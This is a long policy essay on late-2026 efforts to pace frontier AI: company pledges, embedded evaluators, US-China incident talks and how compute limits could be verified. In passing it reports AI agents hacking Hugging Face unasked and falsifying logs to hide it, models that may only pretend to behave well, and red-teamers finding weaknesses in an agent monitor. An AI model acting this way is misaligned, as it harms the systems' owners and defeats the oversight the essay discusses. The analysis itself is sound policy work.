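In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argued that spending more on safety was no longer enough, and that companies had to slow the growth of capabilities so that safety work could keep up. One reason he gave was that since about the summer, AI models had been doing more of the work of building their successors (recursive self-improvement), and progress had sped up sharply. He was also alarmed that OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging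 Face in July without being asked to. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable group of models could take over the entire internet.

Amodei did not propose to halt training. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to show researchers how a dangerous one might behave. Today's models do show this, so he thought an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps:

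1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators continuing access, much like an employee's, to check its safety work.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, taking seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance.

Only the first step bound Anthropic immediately. It does not slow anything by itself, but companies are unlikely to trust each other's promises to slow down unless someone can check them. The second step may also break antitrust law, because competitors would be agreeing to hold back their products. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, reports that Amodei asked the US government for a narrow waiver. The European Union could not grant one because it abolished individual exemptions in 2004.

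### Support from rivals, refusal from governments

OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed within a day and promised evaluators the same access. Elon Musk, who rents data-centre capacity to Anthropic, wrote "Dario is right" (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). Altman later said he did not mean stopping. Mint's *2 Ways AI Could Go Very Wrong* describes his "narrow middle path" between losing control of AI and letting one person, company or country gain too much power through it.

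President Trump called the push for a slowdown a conspiracy that helps China, and European governments said that halting AI was not an option (Hsiao, *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*, 2026). Amodei wanted China's cooperation but also wanted to keep advanced chips from it. *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that China's foreign ministry warned against "fearmongering" and that a state newspaper called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked what cooperation on safety would look like while the United States restricted China's access to compute. Soviet officials had similarly objected that the Baruch Plan preserved the American lead.

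### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a short statement of safety commitments. Infosecurity Magazine lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. "Super intelligence" is the term Trump has ordered federal agencies to use for AI. The accord describes four layers of control:

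1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and use, and keep it from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

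This structure is sensible because an engineer who built a control is badly placed to judge it, and a board committee can overrule managers who want to release a product. But the accord sets no deadline or penalty. Business Standard notes that it also names no common auditor or testing method, so each company can choose its own evaluator and agree with that evaluator on what to test. The signatories promised to meet regularly to develop standards, and accepted that writing the measures into law might eventually make sense.

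*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". His adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility, while Amodei called the accord only "a start". The accord does not address the speed of development, so Trump could sign it without giving up his objections to a slowdown.

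### Evaluators inside the company

Outside evaluators used to see only what a company chose to send them. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, said in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that it had run informal trials with Anthropic and OpenAI but had no formal agreement on access. It later based its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) on drafts and other material that Anthropic shared. The reviewers had to assume that many of the company's answers were in good faith.

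On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company computers, office space and roughly the same internal access as its own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that they still cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require METR to remove information in a few narrow categories. METR can say publicly whether it thought a removal was justified. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what reviewers could publish.

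Evaluators with this access can compare a company's public claims with its internal records, question its staff, and see how it trained a model. They may notice incidents the company did not report. They cannot stop a release, and they may be unable to tell whether a model is only pretending to behave well. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) notes that Anthropic requires its evaluators to be able to recognise when a test has failed for this reason, but no method reliably detects such failures.

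Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners that banking regulators station inside large banks. Those examiners work for a government that can order a bank to change its practices, whereas METR is there at Anthropic's invitation. The team of six is also very small for a company that had about 5,600 employees on LinkedIn in July, or roughly 930 for each evaluator. Jacob Krell, a security consultant quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, expects the team to spend most of its time keeping up with the documents.

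Anthropic chooses its evaluators, which is the main threat to their independence. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that the evaluators may not own shares in the company or depend on it financially. METR is well placed to meet this condition because it reported about $71 million in new funding commitments in August. Faculty, a commercial firm owned by Accenture that Anthropic is also bringing in, may find it harder. Smaller evaluators also have weaker rights. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, needs the company's approval to publish.

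METR has since published reviews of two other parts of that report. At OpenAI, one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking the system that monitors the company's AI agents and found several new weaknesses. This is good evidence that outsiders can find problems that a company has missed. But Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, complains that both companies, to protect trade secrets, have given outsiders less access than employees have (Mowshowitz).

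### Five principles and a six-week delay

By November, Amodei was asking for legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out five principles for a law on frontier companies and describes the measures Anthropic was already taking. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* stresses that Amodei presented these measures as experiments and did not promise to make them permanent.

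| Principle | What the law would require | What Anthropic has done |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment before release and whenever a company starts training a frontier model or using it internally; reports of serious incidents | Publishes risk reports |
| Testing and auditing | Tests by the government or licensed third parties; regulators could block a model's release, training or internal use | Let METR test Claude Opus 5.5 before release |
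| Embedded evaluators | Employee-like access at every frontier company | Admitted six METR staff |
| Speed limit on self-improvement | A wait of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend, before a much more capable model helps to build its successors | Is trying a 14-day wait |
| Pacing | No training or release above set levels of capability without matching safety | Delayed its next model |

The waiting period addresses the danger that AI models will build their successors ever faster, with no time for people to study each one. If every model needs its predecessor's help and has to wait *W* days for it, then

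new generations per year ≤ 365 / *W*.

A 14-day wait allows at most 26 generations a year, a 60-day wait six, and a 90-day wait four. The rule is a small burden while a new model takes months to build, but it would matter much more if AI cut that time to days. It would not limit how much more capable each generation was than the last. Regulators would also have to define "much more capable" and "safety research", which is exempt from the wait, and companies would have a strong incentive to interpret both terms in their own favor.

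Anthropic put off the first stage of training its next model from November until at least January, to improve its security and alignment. It also moved dozens of technical staff to safety work and planned to move over 100 more. Smaller research projects continued, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). The delay puts Anthropic at a disadvantage if, as Amodei says, the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

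### Pressure from employees

AI company staff called for preparations to slow down before their employers did. In July, 1,224 employees of frontier companies signed a letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI research. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces a count showing that 9.8 percent of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google DeepMind's. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and several of Anthropic's founders, which gave the letter more weight than the percentages alone would.

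In September an Anthropic researcher resigned publicly, warning of catastrophe, days before Amodei published his first essay. *Altman e Musk endossam fala de CEO da Anthropic* (2026) reports that safety researchers who left Anthropic and OpenAI accused the industry of racing towards superintelligence without adequate controls. Later that month The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

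More than two dozen people told Axios in November that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, describes a debate over whether to keep such models for internal use or stop training new ones. Some employees feared that executives would put profit first. Both companies responded in ways that leave the decision to them. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that it might hold back even if that put it at a disadvantage.

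These employees have more bargaining power than the Manhattan Project scientists who petitioned Truman, because rival companies compete to hire them. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic, and that those companies then take more interest in that practice. He has an obvious stake in this account, but the mechanism is plausible. Resigning has a drawback for employees who want their company to be more careful, because it removes a cautious voice from internal debates.

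### How companies kept earlier pledges

In 2023 the Biden administration obtained voluntary commitments from leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta. The commitments included testing models before release and protecting model weights. Eight more companies, among them Nvidia and IBM, joined later (The Verge, *More companies commit to the White House AI safety accord*). *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed about keeping these commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent. The average was a little over half overall and 17 percent for protecting model weights. Because companies may do more than they disclose, particularly about security, low scores do not prove that they broke their commitments, only that the public often could not tell whether they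 had kept them.

Companies have found expensive promises harder to keep. In 2023 OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling superhuman AI. It dissolved the team responsible the next year after the team's leaders left, and Fortune reported that the team had never received that share. Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' capabilities. It dropped that commitment in February 2026, arguing that pausing alone would not help if competitors carried on. Seven months later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development.

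Within five weeks, Anthropic kept its September promise to admit evaluators. That promise was specific, outsiders could see whether the company had kept it, and it was a small burden compared with a delay. Most of the commitments in the White House Accord are also procedural, so the companies will probably carry out many of them, at least on paper. Pledges to hold back a profitable model are much less dependable. Anthropic and OpenAI have continued to release frontier models since September.

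### Who should set the pace

Some critics think Anthropic is using safety to protect its market position. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya said that Amodei's proposals would stop open-source AI and concentrate power in his company. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objected that large companies can afford the lawyers that new rules require, and that Amodei did not explain who would control the regulators (Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026)). Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading after the November essay (Parekh's *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (2026)). One morning's trading is weak evidence of a motive, but it suggests investors did not expect the delay to hurt the company much.

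Amodei's proposals would exempt smaller companies and let regulators block Anthropic's own models, which partly answers the charge of self-interest. The complaint about open models is harder to answer. A developer cannot enforce safeguards on weights it has published, so a rule requiring safety to match capability would probably restrict open models the most. Such a rule may be justified, but it would also help companies that sell access to closed models.

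Other critics consider pacing far too weak. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, said the July letter played down the danger. He doubted that security measures and oversight could contain AI that rapidly improves itself. *Alex Amadori's Shortform* had similarly objected to an earlier essay by Amodei, arguing that the world must restrict the development of powerful AI as well as its release.

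Amodei replies that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because powerful AI would have large benefits, authoritarian states might build it first, and he believes companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz points out that Amodei does not explain why he thinks safe development is possible or how the company would discover that it was wrong. He also wants Amodei to say whether he would support a pause that included every country. This is a fair question, because the concern about authoritarian rivals applies only to a pause that excludes them.

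People who disagree about how much AI development should slow down can still agree that one company cannot slow down on behalf of the others. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, the month in which Anthropic had planned to start its next training run. Amodei himself writes that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution, and he wants AI safety rules to be mandatory, as they are for aircraft and medicines.

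## US-China talks and proposals for verified limits on AI

In his essay of 12 September 2026, Amodei asked democratic governments to try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents that threaten national security. The two sides kept chip export controls out of the talks (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). President Xi Jinping arrived in Washington three days later for a state visit, and by the end of it the two governments had agreed on a dialogue and an incident channel.

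### What the two governments announced

The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" with China to exchange views on risks and benefits, and the next exchange is due by November. The two countries also agreed to set up a communication channel for SI incidents, according to the official fact sheet, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, describes the same two measures but uses the term "AI" throughout instead of "SI".

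The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. *Visit Chalks Out Path to More Stability*, a Chinese state media supplement in the Los Angeles Times, calls the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Neither announcement defines which systems the talks cover, and the difference in names could cause problems if the two governments have different systems in mind.

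The governments differ more on the purpose of the talks. Xi wanted the two countries to prevent misuse of AI and keep it under human control. Trump said before the summit that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Hindustan Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*. After the summit, he told reporters that China wanted to stop American progress because the United States was far ahead, and that the leaders had not spent much time on the subject, the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan reported.

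Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, warned that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). China's foreign ministry, by contrast, wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, with the American talks alongside it, according to the Hong Kong news service etnet. The September deal seems closer to the American idea of limited talks on safety and warnings, as a reporter suggested to the ministry.

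The UN General Assembly created two bodies for AI in August 2025. One is a scientific panel of 40 experts who summarise the evidence on AI's risks and benefits each year. The other is a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with meetings planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. They may help governments agree on what the risks are, but they have no inspectors and cannot bind any country.

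### What counts as an incident

Neither government has explained which incidents would be serious enough to use the channel or what each would tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country. Nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July and tried to hide it by falsifying logs. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital.

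Triolo adds that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The United States has no federal law requiring this, and even New York's 72-hour reporting deadline may be too slow for an attack by runaway software.

The threshold for an alert is also hard to set. A low threshold requires each government to reveal many weaknesses in its companies' systems, but with a high one, a small failure may begin to spread without triggering an alert. Governments will also be more willing to report accidents than deliberate attacks, since an attacker has no reason to announce itself. A government's first message about an accident could be short and still useful if it explained that the software was its own, that nobody had ordered the attack, and how to block it.

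### The Shenzhen meeting

On 10 November Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Bessent then told CNBC the two leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement.

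No written statement after the meeting contained this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In the Chinese account, Xi spoke more generally of keeping AI under human control. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) presents this account alongside Bessent's. More than a week later, neither government had explained how the understanding would work or who would monitor it, as Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

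The understanding is broader than one from 2024, in which the two countries affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. But it is vaguer, because an officer who approves a machine's recommendation in a few seconds counts as "involved". Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on such recommendations.

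On 20 November Trump announced that he and Xi would also set up "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details. It is unclear whether the dialogue held its November round. The two leaders expect to meet again in Miami in December.

### The hotline and the Incidents at Sea Agreement

An article in War on the Rocks (2026) classifies the dialogue and the incident channel as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that reduce misunderstanding between rivals without limiting anyone's capabilities. Neither includes verification or enforcement, and neither restricts what AI the two countries can build.

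The incident channel resembles the hotline that the United States and the Soviet Union set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. In 1967, Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty* during a war with Israel's neighbours. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that American aircraft were flying towards the ship to investigate. Soviet commanders might otherwise have thought that the United States was joining the war. In 1987 the two countries added centres for exchanging notifications, which have also handled cyber incidents since 2013.

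The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 went further by setting rules of conduct for American and Soviet warships, which had been harassing and sometimes hitting each other. It set out how ships should keep clear of each other, banned mock attacks on the other side's ships, and had the two navies meet every year to discuss complaints. It did not limit the number of ships. The United States and China have no comparable agreement for AI yet. One might require companies to keep their AI agents out of the other country's hospitals and power grids, and have engineers meet every year to review any breaches.

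Governments can easily abandon such measures. In 2023 Russia stopped sharing the military information it had promised other European countries. Hotlines also work only if both sides are willing to use them. China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

Even so, an incident channel would take little to set up and could prevent a dangerous mistake. The War on the Rocks article mentions a false, AI-generated intelligence report that nearly started a war between the United States and China in the spring of 2026. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most that current relations allow.

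### Declaring large training runs

Mark Daley describes a more demanding agreement in War on the Rocks. The United States and China would have to declare any training run above a set amount of computation before it began, and allow monitoring. They could still train models of any size. Each would get some warning of what the other was building, and a later treaty could use the same declarations and monitoring to enforce a cap.

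National laws would require AI companies, cloud providers and owners of large clusters to keep records that reveal tampering. A technical secretariat under both governments would compare the records with chip inventories and other evidence, and ask for access to a site if there were discrepancies. The governments would agree in advance on what counted as a serious breach and on its consequences.

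### How large a secret run would be

The number of chips in a training run depends on the total computation *C*, the speed of each chip *r*, the share of that speed that the developer achieves *u*, and the time available *t*:

chips needed = *C* / (*r* × *u* × *t*).

Suppose a developer wants to perform 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days (8.64 million seconds). If each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, about as many as an H100, and the developer achieves 40 percent of that rate, it needs about 29,000 chips. At 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling, the chips draw about 40 megawatts, roughly as much as 30,000 American homes.

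Satellites can photograph a building of this size, its cooling equipment and its power lines, and electricity records can confirm how much power it uses. But neither shows what the chips are calculating. Many AI data centres draw far more than 40 megawatts, so a developer could hide the run inside a known site. A developer could also take a year, using about 7,900 chips and 11 megawatts, or spread the work over several sites.

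### Chip registers and random checks

A register would list every advanced chip with its owner and location. It could start at the factories, since so few companies make these chips. Inspectors would then choose chips at random and ask to examine them. If a fraction *q* of the chips is missing or altered, a sample of *n* includes at least one of them with probability

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

If 1 percent of the registered chips are missing or altered, a random sample of 300 has a 95 percent probability of including at least one of them. This is true whether the register lists 100,000 chips or several million, so inspectors need to check relatively few. But a secret run needs the same number of chips however large the register is, so the sample must grow with the register. In a register of ten million, 29,000 chips are 0.29 percent, and inspectors would have to examine about 1,030 for the same probability.

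Inspectors would need to test the chips, because the group in the Super Micro case allegedly fooled inspectors with labelled replicas. They would also need a rule for chips that are genuinely lost or broken, such as requiring owners to keep broken ones until someone has checked them. Location checks built into the chips could reduce how much inspectors need to travel.

Chips that never entered the register are a bigger problem. If Epoch AI's estimate of smuggling is right, 29,000 chips amount to less than 5 percent of the computing power that smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025. China would have to declare hardware obtained in breach of American law, and would probably do so only if the United States promised not to punish the owners. American inspectors would also want to see what Huawei's suppliers produce, and China might regard such inspections as industrial espionage.

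### Records of what the chips have done

Inspectors who find a registered chip still need to know how its owner has used it. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a fingerprint of the weights they are training. The fingerprint is a short string of digits that changes if any of the weights change. The developer stores its data, code and intermediate versions of the model. An inspector picks one stretch of the training, repeats it on a computer that both sides trust, and checks that the result matches the fingerprint. The inspector can do this inside the developer's building, so the weights never leave.

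Reliable records would also allow inspectors to account for computation as the IAEA accounts for plutonium. A site with 100,000 of the chips above performs about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a year, so a secret run of 10²⁶ FLOP would use about 8 percent of its computation. If the accounts have a standard error of 1 percent and inspectors accept a 5 percent rate of false alarms, they would almost certainly detect the run. At a company with a million chips, the same run would be only 0.8 percent of the total, and inspectors would detect it about one time in five. For large companies, inspectors would therefore need separate accounts for each site or the ability to examine individual jobs.

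### Whistleblowers and intelligence

Hardware checks cannot find an undeclared data centre, but people who work there might report it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) catalogues 28 mechanisms for checking limits on AI research and puts whistleblowers first among those for finding secret projects. Scher suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families, and paying rewards like those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

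Intelligence agencies could look for chip purchases, unusual hiring and researchers who have stopped publishing. Flerov guessed at the American bomb project in 1942 because researchers had stopped publishing. Scher expects AI research to be harder to detect than past weapons programmes, since chips and data centres are its only inputs with a notable physical presence. International inspectors could follow up on any leads with interviews and searches. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members demand short-notice inspections anywhere in another member's territory, but no member has ever done so.

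A secret project may keep its staff quiet for a long time. The Soviet biological weapons programme employed thousands of people and had been running for more than fifteen years when Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its leading scientists, defected in 1989. AI projects move much faster. Whistleblowers would do more to deter companies, whose employees can change jobs and speak to journalists, than to deter a military laboratory in a closed country.

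### What monitoring gives away

Daley worries most that each improvement in monitoring also reveals more secrets. Coe and Vaynman found the same trade-off in nuclear arms control, and AI makes it worse in two ways. First, a data centre may serve customers, intelligence agencies and the armed forces at once, so an inspector checking one training run may learn about the other work done there. Second, an analyst with good AI tools can infer secrets from records that look harmless. For example, the timing of a company's reports could reveal how often it runs experiments, and chip failures could reveal how dependable a country's computing is. A government also has to consider what a rival with better tools might learn from stored records years later.

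Daley proposes designing monitoring to separate evidence of compliance from other information and to let the inspected country check what the monitors collected and kept. The neutron detector did something similar for missiles under the INF Treaty. For AI, Scher suggests software that reads a company's code and reports only violations. Inspectors must be sure that the company gave the software all its code and did not trick it. Daley concedes that nobody knows whether such a separation would hold against a determined state.

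Baker, whose study of nuclear verification covers the IAEA's record, is more optimistic. He concluded in 2023 that governments could reduce the foreseeable difficulties of verifying AI agreements to a level they had managed in nuclear arms control. But they would first have to develop secure, affordable ways to check hardware without exposing secrets, and start an incomplete system that they could expand quickly once the political will existed.

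Panda and his co-author James McKeon, who both come from nuclear policy, also recommend doing the technical work before a deal looks likely. They propose exchanges between verification experts, which have a good precedent from 1988, when American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. Two years later their governments ratified a treaty they had signed in 1974.

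Panda and McKeon also warn against designing verification around the worst case. No system will find every hidden chip, so a government that demands certainty will never sign an agreement. A better standard is to detect a serious violation in time to respond. For a training run this leaves little time, because once the run ends the developer can copy the weights in less than an hour. Inspectors who found the 29,000 chips on day 90 would have ten days to act before the run ended.

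### Smaller runs and small experiments

The efficiency gains that make legal thresholds less effective also shrink the training run that inspectors must find. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, the run in the example above changes as follows for a model of the same ability.

| Years later | Computation needed (FLOP) | Chips for 100 days | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 29,000 | 40 MW |
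| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 4,800 | 7 MW |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 800 | 1.1 MW |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²³ | 130 | 0.2 MW |

With the slower estimate of a halving every eight months, the run would still need about 3,600 chips after two years. Daley's agreement can tolerate some decline in the number of chips needed, because it is meant to give warning of the newest models, and developers usually use efficiency gains to make those more capable. But a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would already miss most of Anthropic's 2026 models. The two governments could lower the threshold, but they would then have to monitor many more companies.

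A treaty meant to halt progress would have to restrict research as well, since better algorithms can make up for a shortage of chips. Scher, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours such a halt, acknowledges that this would be difficult. He cites a study which found that researchers had developed about half of the algorithmic innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Eight such chips draw about 11 kilowatts, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

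Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large models, however, so researchers would eventually need a bigger and more visible cluster to test them. Scher also estimates that only tens of thousands of people can contribute to frontier research, few enough for inspectors to interview. He speculates that a credible ban would cut such research to 1 to 10 percent of its earlier level. AI systems are already taking over part of this work, and they are much easier to copy and hide than researchers.

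### Why a leader would join

The country that is ahead may not want an agreement. Daley accepts that mutual warning appeals to both sides only if neither expects a small lead to become a lasting monopoly. If the leading country does expect this, warning only helps its rival react, and better inspection technology will not make it want an agreement. Trump's remark that China wants to stop American progress because the United States is ahead suggests that he sees the matter this way. China, for its part, would resist any cap that kept it in second place.

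The country in the lead has two reasons to reconsider. Its lead may not last, since Chinese developers have been publishing models only months behind the best American ones. A dangerous accident in a rival's laboratory could also harm it, however far ahead it is. The second reason is probably more persuasive to a confident government, because it does not require admitting that the other side might catch up. Baker, Panda and McKeon offer no technical solution to this problem. Panda and McKeon expect politics to remain the main obstacle, so early technical work would mostly shorten the delay once political leaders wanted a deal.

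### An "IAEA for AI" or a treaty between two powers

OpenAI's leaders suggested in May 2023 that the world would eventually need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence. Panda and McKeon say that writers on AI often confuse the IAEA's work with arms control. The IAEA checks countries' civilian nuclear work, while arms control inspectors check rival governments' weapons.

| | "IAEA for AI" | US-China treaty |
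|---|---|---|
| Whom it would check | Companies and data centres in many countries | The American and Chinese governments, and the companies under them |
| What it would check | That declared computing power serves only permitted civilian purposes | That each side declares its large runs or stays below an agreed limit, including in military projects |
| Who would do the checking | An international agency | The two governments or a joint secretariat, helped by their own satellites and spies |
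| What would count as a violation | Secretly diverting chips to a forbidden use, or refusing inspection | An undeclared run, or one above the limit |
| Likely gap | The military projects of the most powerful states | Chips and cloud services in other countries |

An international agency could apply one set of rules to many countries, but it would first need to define which uses of AI are forbidden. The IAEA can measure quantities of plutonium, but counting chips would not reveal their use, because the same chips can train a medical model or a hacking model. If the agency copied the Non-Proliferation Treaty, it might also exempt the leading countries' military work from inspection, which is the work the United States and China would most want to check in each other.

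A bilateral treaty would deal with that work directly, and only two countries would have to sign it. It is also easier to reconcile with the Trump administration's objections to global governance, and Trump described his guardrails as something for "the two of us". But Daley notes that even a bilateral agreement would need help from other countries that host chips and cloud services. Otherwise a company could move its largest training run to a data centre in the Gulf or Southeast Asia, where neither government would have the right to inspect it.

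## How far the nuclear comparison holds

Governments have controlled physical things better than information in both the nuclear and AI cases. Libya got complete centrifuge drawings but no rotating parts. Chinese AI companies are short of chips, yet Anthropic says some have distilled its models.

| Case | Target | Main mechanism | What held | What leaked | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | Uranium mines and dangerous plants | International ownership | Nothing | Wartime bomb secrets | Never took effect |
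| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Spread of the bomb | Treaty and inspections | Nine nuclear states, not 15 to 25 | Secret programmes | Since 1970 |
| Centrifuge controls | Designs and parts | Export lists | Libya enriched nothing | Khan's sales to three countries | Since 1974 |
| US-Russian limits | Missiles and warheads | Treaties, satellites, inspectors | Most limits | A few violations; weapons outside the treaties | 1972 to February 2026 |
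| Norm of non-use | Nuclear attack | Stigma, alongside deterrence | No use in war | Nuclear threats | Since 1945 |
| Chip controls | China's AI compute | Export licences | A shortage in China | Smuggling and rental abroad | Since 2022 |
| Model weights and methods | Frontier abilities | Secrecy and restricted access | A short head start | Distillation and open release | About 3 to 10 months per model |
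| Legal powers | Release of frontier models | Export law and published duties | Withdrawal of two models | Open and foreign models | 18 days for the withdrawal order; EU duties since 2025 |
| Company restraint | Pace of development | Pledges and outside evaluators | Evaluators' access, one delay | Dropped pledges | Current round since September 2026 |
| US-China talks | AI incidents | Dialogue and a warning channel | Too early to tell | No limits to breach | Since September 2026 |

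The last column makes the AI controls look weaker than they may prove to be, because the oldest is only four years old. Nuclear controls looked no better at that age. Four years after Hiroshima, the Baruch Plan had failed, the Soviet Union had the bomb, and no international inspectors were checking uranium. The historian Röhrlich points out in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that governments took more than a decade to build the first international nuclear authority. Several people who shaped the early nuclear order thought they could not stop the bomb from spreading.

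### Where AI differs

Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, as AI Frontiers notes. A government can guard an enrichment plant without disturbing hospitals or banks, but it cannot restrict general AI models without such disruption, because people use them in most kinds of office work. Such wide use weakens the main lesson of 1946, that governments should take the dangerous part of an industry out of national and private hands. The dangerous part of AI is often also the useful part. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) gives the example of a system that helps chemists design drugs and could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin.

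Private companies build most AI, whereas governments built nuclear weapons and still hold all of them. Klyman and Piliero count 51 notable AI models built by companies in 2023 and two built by governments. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports that experts meeting in Washington concluded that the American government cannot rely on secrecy or direct control for a technology that others are building. War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset* contrasts armies that guard their warheads with companies that earn money by distributing their models as widely as possible.

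Two governments could settle nuclear arms control between them because every missile belonged to one of the signatories. That lesson applies less well to AI because private companies develop it. But private development also makes domestic control easier, since the US government has legal power over American companies that it never had over Soviet missile forces. For example, it got Anthropic to withdraw two models by sending a letter.

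The lesson of South Africa and Libya, that a country can give up a dangerous capability and prove it, applies poorly to AI models because they are easy to copy. Inspectors could measure South Africa's uranium, but they would have no comparable material to measure if a company promised to delete a model and kept a copy on a few hard drives. Users of a published model also need much less practice than Khan's customers did, because the file already contains the ability. The need for tacit knowledge still slows companies that want to train their own frontier models.

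Inspectors can see a large data centre, but they learn less from its size than they would from a quantity of plutonium. In an essay for the Washington meeting, the nuclear analyst Ankit Panda explained that physics largely determines how much fissile material is significant. Nobody can name a comparable amount of compute, because data, training methods and model design also matter. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) adds that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that other experts can check independently, and that no such method can detect harmful AI behaviour before it happens.

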